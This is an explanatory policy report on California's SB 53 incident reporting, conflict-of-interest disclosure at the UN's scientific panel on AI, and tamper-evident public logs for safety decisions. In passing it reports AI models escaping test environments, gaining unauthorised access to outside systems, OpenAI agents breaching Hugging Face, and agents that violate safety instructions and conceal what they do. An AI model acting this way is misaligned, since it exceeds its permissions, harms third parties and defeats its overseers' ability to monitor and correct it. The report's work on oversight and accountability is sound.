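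The breach would still have to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and SB 53 gives no method for measuring that. Snow also testified before the investigators published their findings in late August. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain why this one did not qualify.

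Unclear thresholds have helped companies avoid disclosure before. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews nine safety-critical US industries, including carmaking. When federal rules did not make clear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that the problems were defects or concerned safety. One later recalled vehicles over the same problems that investigators had identified.

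### What a count of zero would mean

Mission Local reported that SB 53 also did not cover several other incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to outside systems. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities elsewhere. The annual summary could still correctly report no critical safety incidents for that period.

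A report of no incidents would be ambiguous, like a count of zero employee concerns at OpenAI, because companies might have failed to report incidents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The Legislature had removed the bill's requirement for independent audits, so the office has no routine outside check on whether companies report everything they should.

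The high threshold also excludes most near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a reporting system that mostly covers deaths and injuries will miss most of the incidents people could learn from.

Even a complete count of incidents would not show how often AI use leads to one. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that raw counts do not show whether an AI system is more harmful or just more widely used. If incidents doubled from four to eight while use of the models tripled, incidents per use would have fallen by a third. To report a rate, the office would need some measure of use, such as the hours AI agents had worked.

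### When there are too few incidents to hide

Removing companies' names from reports hides their identities best when the reports cover many companies. In January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to be covered by SB 53, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The law probably covers others by now, but very few companies can afford to train such large models.

If the summary lists one injury caused by loss of control of a model, and newspapers have reported only one such injury that year, readers will know which company was responsible. If the summary adds that the model was in internal use, they will also learn a detail that the news may not have reported.

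A developer can learn even more by subtracting its own reports from the total. If there were only two developers and the summary listed three cases of deception, a developer that had reported two would know that the other had reported the third.

Statistical agencies often deal with small numbers by hiding them or adding random errors. An imagined year shows what either method could do to California's summary:

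| Type of incident | True count | Counts below five hidden | Random noise added, then rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or altered weights | 0 | Hidden | 1 |
| Catastrophic harm | 0 | Hidden | 0 |
| Injury from loss of control | 1 | Hidden | 0 |
| Deception of the developer | 3 | Hidden | 5 |
| Total | 4 | Hidden | 6 |

Hiding every count below five leaves no counts in this table. In a year with more incidents, the office might also have to hide some larger counts to protect the small ones. For example, if it published a total of nine and a count of six, and only one other type of incident had any cases, readers could subtract to find that the hidden count was three.

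Adding random noise allows every count in the table to be published but makes small counts unreliable. A standard method, differential privacy, adds a random number to each count so that no single incident has much effect on the published figure. In a common version, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, which is 47% of a count of three. About 14% of the time, it would move the count by more than two. The same noise would hardly matter for a count of 300, because its standard deviation would be about half a percent of the count.

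This noise gives limited protection. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular incident was in the data could become at most 73% sure after seeing the published count. If one company had several incidents, the office would need to add more noise to hide them all. Comparing years would be harder still, because both counts contain noise. The noise in the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2, so an apparent rise from three incidents to five could easily be due to noise.

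Summaries of incidents that are already public would be more useful if they named the company. It is publicly known that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, so hiding the name in an official summary would protect very little and would make it harder to compare the company's account with the state's. SB 53 requires the summary to be anonymous, so California would have to change the law to name companies.

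### Does secrecy produce better reports?

The Legislature said it kept the individual reports secret because they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The reports may also contain trade secrets. As with the White House's testing framework, these are better reasons to withhold technical details than basic facts such as the company's name or the date.

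Another argument is that people report more when they expect confidentiality. The best example is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs the system and removes identifying details from the reports, which the aviation regulator generally cannot use to punish anyone. Wei and Heim found that the system had revealed hazards that other sources had not.

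However, confidentiality was only part of that bargain. SB 53 keeps a developer's report from the public but contains no similar promise that the Attorney General will not use the report against the developer. For example, if a report showed that a large developer had broken its own safety policy, the Attorney General could seek a fine.

US railways tried to copy the aviation system. Their version was also confidential and run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. Companies evidently need to believe that reporting will achieve something, and an annual table with most of its numbers missing is unlikely to convince them of that. Wei and Heim also doubted that competing AI developers would share information as willingly as airlines.

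Developers covered by SB 53 cannot opt out of reporting, which weakens the argument that secrecy is needed to get any reports. By one estimate, 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's main safety database come from manufacturers, who are required to submit them. But a company that fears lawsuits may write as little as it can or keep fewer records. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports, though their answers may not match what they would do.

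Compulsory reporting to an enforcer can also change behaviour. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim cite, found that identity-theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. This supports reporting to an enforcer and setting clear thresholds, but it does not show that the public needs to see each report.

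Wei and Heim found that few systems both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible, because fear of punishment discourages frank reports. They suggested that governments might need a separate system for each purpose. California could use detailed technical accounts for learning and keep them confidential, while publishing the company, date and type of each serious incident.

### Holding the agency to account

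None of the arguments for secrecy justifies hiding how well the Office of Emergency Services does its own job. SB 53 requires the office's annual summary to describe developers' incidents, but not what the office did about them.

Two agencies that each receive three reports in a year could publish the same summary, with three incidents and no names, even if they handle the reports very differently. One might review them within a week and refer the most serious to the Attorney General, while the other might take ten months to review them and do nothing further.

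A few more figures would distinguish them:

| Figure | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Reports received from developers and from the public | Whether anyone uses the system |
| Reports reviewed, and reports still waiting | Whether the office is keeping up |
| Reports that did not qualify, with the reasons | How the office interprets the threshold |
| Reports escalated to the Attorney General or other agencies | Whether serious reports lead to action |
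| Cases closed, with the outcomes | Whether developers made any changes |
| Typical and longest times to review and close a case | How quickly the office responds |
| Items left out of the summary, by legal ground | How often the office relies on each exemption |

The figures on escalation matter because the office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, as the Institute for Law & AI noted. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53.

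Publishing these figures would reveal less about any one developer than a table of incidents would, especially if the office combined reports from developers and the public. But if the numbers were small, readers might still connect a single escalated case with a later lawsuit. The office might also close cases too quickly in order to improve its average. This would be easier to notice if it reported the outcomes of closed cases and how many it later reopened.

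An agency may not want to publish such figures, or even to receive many reports. Wei and Heim observed that regulators sometimes have an incentive not to seek incident reports, because a large number could make them look bad. California's emergency agency has less reason to worry about this because it does not regulate AI companies, but it works for the governor, who signed the law and has promoted it as a national model.

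### Proposals for wider reporting

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI itself asked California to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That description closely matches the breach. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

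*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, presented SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before governments choose stricter rules. Companies would manage the risks and disclose what they found, and the state would check their claims. The report concluded that California would have to ensure the government received enough information about serious incidents, and that the state's early choices about how to sort that information would shape its approach for years.

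Its contributors know the subject well, but some are not independent of those who will apply the law or have to follow it. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and an adviser to the project now works at OpenAI. Kevin Wei worked on both the Carnegie report and the study of nine industries, so they are not entirely separate sources.

The state issued its own recommendations on 18 November. They would broaden incident reporting and cut the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to work with the Legislature on "full incident reporting". In the same week, the Attorney General sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its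 agents, a kind of conduct that the state's reporting law had failed to cover.

A lower reporting threshold would make the annual summary more informative and could ease the problem of small numbers. If developers reported 40 incidents, ten of each of four types, the office would not have to hide any of the counts under a rule of five. But too low a threshold could make serious incidents hard to pick out among trivial ones. The public would still see only totals unless the Legislature also changed the disclosure rules.

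New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to METR's (2026) comparison of the laws, it largely follows California's but requires developers to report critical incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. IAPP's *The new frontier* noted that it does not match California's whistleblower protections. Illinois will also require reports within 72 hours. From 2028, it will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year and publish redacted copies of the auditors' reports, so the public will know which company each audit concerns.

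A developer may therefore have to report the same incident to three states. If each state published an anonymous count, readers could not add the counts to get a total, because they could not tell which incidents appeared more than once. The states could avoid this by giving each incident a shared reference number, which would not have to reveal the developer's name.

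## The UN's AI panel and a proposal to publish conflicts of interest as a count

California plans to count AI incidents without naming the companies involved. In September 2026, two economists proposed treating experts' conflicts of interest in a similar way, with a panel publishing how many of its members have ties that favour each conclusion, but not which members. The same month, a news investigation accused the United Nations' scientific panel on AI of having close ties to the funders of companies it had assessed.

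### Forty members and few procedures

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. It publishes a report each year and shorter briefs when it sees a need, but it cannot regulate anyone. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives it 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation.

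More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The Inquirer reported that the United States objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen them. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. The panel's public list, *Panel Members*, gives the nominee's job as managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank, a narrower role than the one Ukraine described.

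The resolution requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and to keep doing so once appointed. It does not specify whether anyone must publish these declarations, who should review them or when a member must withdraw from a topic. It also has no rule for handling disagreement among members.

Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explained that these gaps exist because governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. He pointed out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to write its rules themselves. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a body of all member governments sets the rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

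### A report by broad consensus

The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. According to the report's web page, the central warning was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) credits its full text to all 40 members of the UN panel. Its disclaimer describes "a broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Any member can therefore disown any sentence, and readers cannot tell which sentences members disagree with. Yet according to the report, the panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus.

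Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained that the panel had smoothed over its disagreements. They quoted the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which is stronger than the actual wording, but their argument does not depend on the difference. They expected 40 experts from many fields and regions to disagree, and thought that much of the panel's value lay in showing where its members disagreed.

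Tucker and colleagues gave the choice of topics as an example. The report emphasized AI's catastrophic risks and covered the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause in much less depth. They noticed that this emphasis matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They did not doubt those members' integrity, but without an account of how the panel ranked its topics, readers could not tell whether it had judged these risks to be the most important or had simply reflected its members' interests.

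The same problem affects smaller choices, such as how the report defines AI. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects that the definition avoids mentioning the people who develop and train AI. Because the report is a consensus text, readers cannot tell whether any of the panel's 40 members raised the same objection. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is partly a political judgement, even for a panel with a scientific mandate.

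On interests, Tucker and colleagues found that the report named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and included no declarations by individual members. They stressed that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They compared three other bodies:

| Body | What happens to experts' declarations |
|---|---|
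| European Medicines Agency | The public can search each expert's form in a database |
| World Health Organization | It discloses members' interests before meetings and reports |
| IPCC | Members declare in confidence, and a standing committee reviews the forms |

Tucker and colleagues wanted the UN panel to follow the first model. They also asked for a standing committee on conflicts, rules on when members must withdraw, and a published method for reaching conclusions when members disagree. They disclosed, as an interest of their own, that Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

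They were also unsure whether governments could filter the panel's findings. The panel's FAQ answers part of this by stating that the findings are not subject to UN review or approval, but it also states that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the panel's secretariat. Oweke recalled that governments had been unwilling to give that office the job and had wanted to draw on a wider group of UN agencies.

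### The dispute over funding ties

On 21 September, the panel published its first brief, which assessed the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. In its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the panel blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. Because the panel was now judging an incident at a named company, any ties between its members and that company's backers mattered more than they had in July.

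Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in the British outlet Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the large AI companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The article, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

The UN's public documents are consistent with that acknowledgement but do not show how serious the conflicts are. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts but does not forbid them, so having one is not necessarily a breach. The panel's FAQ presents disclosure as the main safeguard of members' impartiality. But the public list of members gives their posts and only occasionally mentions who funds their work, so readers cannot use it to check a claim about a member's funding or to find out whether the member had declared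 it.

Members' main jobs are much easier to check. Oweke counted four members who work mainly for big American technology companies, and the list shows one each at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce.

A tie to a funder also does not show that the money changed a finding. The September brief was unflattering to OpenAI, but that does not prove neutrality. A donor might fund both an AI company and researchers who warn about AI, and it would be hard to tell in which direction that money influences the researchers.

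### Named reports, anonymous leanings

Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026), in *Anonymous Accountability*, used a mathematical model to ask how much a panel should publish about its members' conflicts. In the model every expert has a leaning, which could come from a financial tie, an employer's mandate or a long commitment to one method. The panel can publish each expert's leaning, publish none of them, or publish only how many experts lean each way. Events happen in this order:

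1. The panel commits publicly to one of the three policies.
2. Each expert answers the same yes-or-no question in a sealed, signed report. Nobody can change a report after filing it, and nobody yet knows how many colleagues lean each way.
3. An auditor releases whatever the policy allows.
4. Outsiders read the reports and make their decision.
5. The truth comes out, and outsiders revise their opinion of each expert's ability.

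Experts' names appear on the reports under all three policies, and only their leanings can be anonymous. Unlike in a secret ballot, an expert who turns out to be wrong still takes personal blame.

As in earlier models of career concerns, the expert wants outsiders to think she is capable. She reports her evidence when it agrees with her leaning. When the two conflict, she weighs the consequences of going against her leaning, such as displeasing a sponsor, against the likely effect on her reputation.

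### Why a count can be as informative as a list

Suppose three experts assess an AI model that is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each expert's evidence is right 80% of the time. When the evidence conflicts with her leaning, she follows it half the time. Two experts report "dangerous" and one reports "safe".

An expert who leans towards "safe" will report "dangerous" 40% of the time if the model is dangerous (0.8 × 0.5) and 10% of the time if it is safe (0.2 × 0.5). Her report of danger should therefore multiply the odds of danger by four. The same method gives the other multipliers:

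| | Reports "dangerous" | Reports "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Leans towards "safe" | × 4 | × 2/3 |
| Leans towards "dangerous" | × 3/2 | × 1/4 |

Now suppose the auditor announces that one of the three leans towards "dangerous", without saying who. If it is one of the two who reported danger, the multipliers are 3/2, 4 and 2/3, which multiply to 4. If it is the one who reported "safe", they are 4, 4 and 1/4, which also multiply to 4. The odds of danger are 4 to 1 either way, or 80%, so knowing the name would not change the estimate.

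This works because each "safe" leaning in place of a "dangerous" one raises the odds by the same factor, 8/3, whichever report the expert filed. Only the number of such experts matters. The number matters a great deal, however, as the same three reports show:

| Experts who lean towards "dangerous" | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| One | 80% |
| Two | 60% |
| Three | 36% |
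| Not disclosed | 65% |

If all three experts lean towards "dangerous", the model is probably safe even though two of them reported danger. The third expert's report of "safe" counts for more because it went against her leaning, while the other two reports were expected.

Lukyanov and Salakhov proved that the count and the full list are equally informative for a panel of any size, as long as the experts behave the same way under both policies. The result also depends on how leanings affect reports. In their counterexample, two experts lean in different directions and file opposite reports. With the same reports and the same count, the chance that the statement in question is true is either 35% or 77%, depending on which expert has which leaning.

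In the three-expert example, the names would also matter if one expert had much better evidence than the others or were more willing to go against her leaning. The UN panel includes machine-learning researchers, a journalist, a philosopher and a specialist in children's rights. They are unlikely to be equally reliable on every question, so publishing only a count of conflicts would probably lose some information.

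### How naming a conflict excuses a biased report

Experts may behave differently under different policies. In the model, disclosing a conflict by name makes an expert less likely to follow the evidence, although one might expect shame to have the opposite effect.

Suppose that half of all experts are good, with evidence that is right 90% of the time, and the rest are right 70% of the time. Nobody knows who is good, including the experts. One expert leans towards "safe", but her evidence suggests danger. As before, experts follow such evidence half the time. Once the truth is known, outsiders estimate the chance that she is good, which was 50% at the start:

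| Truth and report | Leaning secret | Leaning named |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, and she reported "dangerous" | 53.8% | 56.3% |
| Dangerous, but she reported "safe" | 42.9% | 45.8% |
| Safe, and she reported "safe" | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| Safe, but she reported "dangerous" | 42.9% | 25.0% |

If outsiders know her leaning, a mistaken "safe" report harms her less, because they attribute some of the mistake to bias instead of incompetence. A mistaken "dangerous" report harms her much more, because she had no motive to make it. Her evidence must have been wrong, and only a quarter of the experts with wrong evidence are good.

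Her evidence is right 80% of the time, so following it improves her expected reputation under either policy. But the gain is 6.6 percentage points if her leaning is secret and only 2.8 if it is made public. If going against her leaning would have a downside for her, she is more likely to do it when outsiders do not know her leaning.

Lukyanov and Salakhov compared this reward across the three policies. In a large panel where hardly any experts go against their leanings, the rewards under naming, secrecy and a count are in the ratio 1:4:5, regardless of how good the evidence is. The ratio applies only while such experts are rare. In the example, secrecy gives about 2.4 times the reward that naming gives. If every expert always followed the evidence, all three policies would give the same reward.

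Publishing a count can work better than secrecy because outsiders can compare the count with the experts' reports. Suppose 18 of 40 experts lean towards "dangerous", and the model turns out to be dangerous. If everyone had followed their leaning, 18 would have been right. If 19 were right, at least one expert must have correctly gone against their leaning, and since outsiders don't know who, all 19 get some of the credit. If only 17 were right, at least one expert must have abandoned a correct leaning, and all 23 who were wrong get some of the blame. An expert with good evidence can increase the number of correct reports by reporting what it shows.

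This effect needs a fairly large panel. On the scale where naming gives 1 and secrecy gives 4, a count gives about 3.1 for five experts, 4.0 for ten, where it first exceeds secrecy, and 4.75 for 40. A five-member safety panel that cared only about this incentive would keep its members' leanings secret, but outsiders would then know less about how to interpret its reports.

Lukyanov and Salakhov also found conditions in which experts would all simply report their leanings under naming or secrecy, while some honesty would be possible under a count. These conditions are narrow, because they require the experts' evidence to be right less than about 72% of the time on average. Even then, the experts might all still report their leanings under a count. Lukyanov and Salakhov did not run an experiment, and they did not claim that any existing institution uses exactly this policy.

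### Trying the policy on the UN panel

The UN panel is the size the policy needs, and its members must already declare their interests. It fits the model's other assumptions less well.

An auditor would have to decide which way each interest would bias a member on each question. A Google DeepMind employee who assesses an incident at OpenAI might gain by making a competitor look careless, or by protecting the whole industry from stricter rules. Lukyanov and Salakhov wanted experts to know the method of classification before they file their reports, and thought the method would work better for formal ties than for private beliefs. The UN resolution does not provide for an auditor. The basic model also does not allow for members with no leaning, and some members may have none.

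The policy also depends on outsiders not already knowing which way each member leans. Lukyanov and Salakhov acknowledged that a count cannot restore anonymity once members' affiliations have revealed their leanings. Suppose the auditor counted five members with an interest in playing down AI's risks. Many readers would assume, rightly or wrongly, that four of them were the employees of the American technology companies, so only the fifth would have much protection.

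Members also discuss their views publicly. On the day of the September brief, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind told reporters that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. In the announcement of the brief, co-chair Yoshua Bengio said the incident raised "serious questions" about how developers train AI agents. Readers can use such statements to guess at a member's leaning, though these two do not contradict each other and neither shows a conflict of interest.

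Repeated use would weaken the policy further. In the model, experts file their reports before they learn the count. But the UN panel keeps the same members until February 2029, according to Minkara, so after one count on the risk of losing control of AI, members could predict the next one fairly well. If a member left and the count changed, readers could also infer something about that member or the replacement.

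Events will probably also never settle most of the panel's findings. Nobody can mark "safeguards cannot keep pace" as simply right or wrong, for example. Some of the July report's material would suit the policy better. The report cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems could complete had doubled every four to seven months. Each member could have filed a sealed forecast of whether this would continue for another year, and outsiders could have scored the forecasts afterwards.

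Lukyanov and Salakhov also considered what happens if the truth never comes out. When almost everyone reports their leaning, experts then gain almost nothing by following the evidence, whether their conflicts are named or kept secret. Publishing a count still gives them some reward, because an unexpected report from one expert changes how outsiders read the others. With 40 experts, that reward would be about 2.8 on the same scale. But this result covers only the first small move towards honesty, and they did not show that honest reporting would last.

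The model differs most from the UN panel in assuming that experts never confer. The resolution commits the panel's members to meeting, drafting and reviewing together. They produce one joint text, so outsiders have no individual reports to compare with a count of conflicts.

Before drafting began, the panel could ask each member to answer a few precise questions in a signed, sealed statement, then publish the statements alongside the joint report. Readers would then see where members disagreed and how far the final text had moved from their first opinions. The statements would be most independent in the first year, before members had spent months working together, though career concerns could still affect what members wrote.

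### What a count hides

A count helps outsiders judge the evidence, but they can't use it to judge whether a particular member should have taken part. Ukraine could object to the Russian nominee because it knew his name and something about his employer, and anyone can check Ukraine's description of his job against the public list. With only a count, neither the objection nor the check would be possible.

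Journalists would lose the most. They could not check the auditor's work. If the auditor missed a member's tie, the count would be one too low and nobody outside would notice. They also could not follow one person across several institutions. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, a newsletter commentary, traced Bengio's roles as chair of a report for the British government, adviser to a funding programme and leader of a project that the programme funds. Kahl argued that each role could be properly managed without anyone checking how the roles fit together. Nobody could make or answer that criticism, fair or not, without names.

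A count also treats all ties alike. A member who once received a small consulting fee adds one to the total, and so does a member whose salary depends on an AI company.

Voters have a more distant interest, because they choose some of the governments that appoint the panel. In the session that begins in 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. If voters knew only that nine of the 40 members had ties to AI companies, they would, in Bovens's terms, have information but no individual to hold to account. They could ask their government whether nine was too many, but not why it had supported a particular person.

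Publishing the interests by name and only the leanings as a count would not solve this, because readers could infer most of the leanings from the interests. Releasing the names several years later would not solve it either if experts expected the release, because they would know that they would eventually have the excuse. A panel therefore has to choose between giving outsiders names to investigate and withholding the excuse from its experts.

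For the UN panel, the case for publishing names is stronger than the case for publishing only a count. Outsiders already know many of the members' affiliations, so anonymity has lost much of its benefit, and a count is unlikely to settle the public controversy over the members' interests. A count would suit a large group of little-known reviewers who make separate forecasts that outsiders can later score. Someone would still have to check the auditor's work and remove reviewers with serious conflicts. The IPCC's committee can do this only if its members see the individual forms.

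### Counting disagreement

A better use of counts would be to report disagreement within the UN panel. For each main finding, the panel could publish how many members disagreed and a short statement of their reasons. Meta's Oversight Board publishes its minorities' reasons, but not their number. This would meet one of Tucker and colleagues' main requests without requiring anyone to dissent by name.

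Such a count would protect members of the 40-person panel better than members of a small one. If three of the 40 disagreed with a finding, they could be any of 9,880 groups of three, whereas two dissenters on a panel of five could be any of ten pairs. The published reasons or members' public statements could still identify some of the dissenters.

The panel would also need to decide what counts as disagreement. A member might accept that AI agents sometimes violate instructions but think the report overstates how often, and a yes-or-no count wouldn't show this partial disagreement. Tucker and colleagues suggested standard terms for how confident the panel is in each finding. If each member gave their own confidence estimate, the panel could publish the range, and readers could distinguish a finding that nearly everyone held with moderate confidence from one that split the panel. The next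 annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

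## Public logs of safety decisions

A statement or count from the UN panel would be less useful if the panel could quietly change it later. AI developers often revise their safety policies this way, without telling readers exactly what has changed. A public log lets readers detect such changes.

### Unannounced changes to safety policies

Zhu's *Silent Revision* (September 2026) measured how much of the revision to AI developers' safety policies goes unannounced. Zhu collected the published versions of twelve developers' policies and each company's own account of what it had changed, then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

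A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly the company had promised, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

Four of the twelve pairs came from xAI, which published no account of its changes. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes:

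| How the company's account treated the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Announced it, with its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Mentioned the commitment or its general type, but not how it had changed | 134 | 34% |
| Did not mention it | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's main figure, that 64% of changes were "silent", combines the last two rows. For example, OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The next version of its policy kept only an optional clause on outside testing, and OpenAI did not mention the change in any of the twelve items in its changelog. Google DeepMind removed a figure, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, from one of its danger thresholds, and described the thresholds as "sharpened" in its announcement.

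Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies failed to fully announce 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Most of this gap came from vague announcements, since companies left out both kinds of change altogether at similar rates (33% and 30%).

The exact percentages are uncertain. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. In a sample of fifty items, two other Claude models coded 52% and 55% of them as silent, while Zhu coded 58% as silent. The coders disagreed mainly about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly.

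California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their policies. Zhu argued that a justification explains why a policy changed but not what changed, and that the law should require a list of every changed commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would also show what changed. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five revisions, but not for its largest revision, which contained 86 material changes.

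Outsiders can check such a list only if they have the old version. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file without changing the version number. Most of the differences were trivial, such as corrected spelling. But Meta's replacement for version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework* made two material changes. One deleted the words "match or" from the description of the models the framework covered, so it no longer applied to models that only matched the most capable ones. Zhu could show this because the Internet Archive had kept both files.

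### Fingerprints and chains

A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash or fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, the function Zhu used, nobody knows a practical way to produce two files with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint of Meta's original file begins with 9fa301d and the replacement's begins with 8f88ef3, so a reader who had kept only the original fingerprint could tell that the file had changed, but not how.

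A log can link its entries in a chain by including the previous fingerprint in each new calculation. Small numbers can show how this works. Suppose three decisions are written as the numbers 25, 40 and 12. To get each fingerprint, multiply the previous one by 10, add the new entry, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97:

| Entry | Original log | After someone changes 25 to 26 |
|---|---|---|
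| First | 25 | 26 |
| Second (40) | 10 × 25 + 40 = 290 → 96 | 10 × 26 + 40 = 300 → 9 |
| Third (12) | 10 × 96 + 12 = 972 → 2 | 10 × 9 + 12 = 102 → 5 |

A reader who had written down the final fingerprint, 2, would notice that it was now 5. This calculation is too simple for real use, because a forger could also change 40 to 30 and get back to 2. SHA-256 prevents a forger from restoring the original fingerprint this way.

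According to *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), altering a past record in such a chain invalidates the later entries. However, whoever runs the log can recalculate them. If nobody outside the panel had kept the original fingerprint of 2, the panel could publish the altered log with a final fingerprint of 5, and everything would appear to match. The protection therefore comes from giving the latest fingerprint to people the panel does not control.

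*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes chained logs of this kind to record what AI agents do. Such logs would be easier for an oversight body to run, because it makes far fewer decisions than AI agents do.

### Hash trees

To check an early entry in a long chain, a reader has to recalculate every hash after it. A hash tree makes this faster. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, called the root. With eight entries, the eight hashes are reduced to four, then two, then the root.

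Suppose a reader has the third entry and the root. To prove that the entry is in the log, the panel needs to supply only three hashes:

| Hash the panel supplies | What the reader can then calculate |
|---|---|
| Entry 4 | The hash of entries 3 and 4 |
| Entries 1 and 2 together | The hash of entries 1 to 4 |
| Entries 5 to 8 together | The root |

If the result matches the root, the entry is in the log. Each time the log doubles in size, the proof needs one more hash, so a log of 1,024 entries needs ten. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which the proof for a log of 80 million events was about 3 kilobytes.

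The same method can prove that entries have only been added to a log, never changed or removed. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a technical standard for logging website certificates, gives an example of a log that grows from four entries to seven. A reader who kept the old root needs one more hash, covering the three new entries, to calculate the new root. If the result matches the log's new root, nobody has changed the first four entries.

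A Merkle tree would let a panel prove to a court or a regulator that an entry is in its log without showing them the other entries. A panel that rules on a dozen models a year would not need the tree for speed, because its log would be short enough for anyone to download in full.

### Why outsiders must compare copies

A dishonest panel could keep two logs, showing a regulator one in which it refused a model and the public another in which it approved the same model. Each log would pass every check described so far. The regulator and the public could discover the difference only by comparing roots.

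The public logs of website certificates have the same problem. A browser uses a certificate to check that it has reached the real site, not an impostor's. Companies called certificate authorities issue the certificates, and someone who gets one for a site they don't control can use it to help impersonate a bank or an email service. In 2011, hackers broke into a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, and issued hundreds of fraudulent certificates. This led to Certificate Transparency, a system in which several independent organisations run public logs of certificates.

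Each log signs its root. Anyone can run a monitor, a program that checks new entries for suspicious ones. The Certificate Transparency project says that browsers such as Chrome and Safari require evidence that at least two logs have accepted a certificate. Monitors protect a browser's users only if the monitors and the browser see the same log contents, according to MIT's notes on the system.

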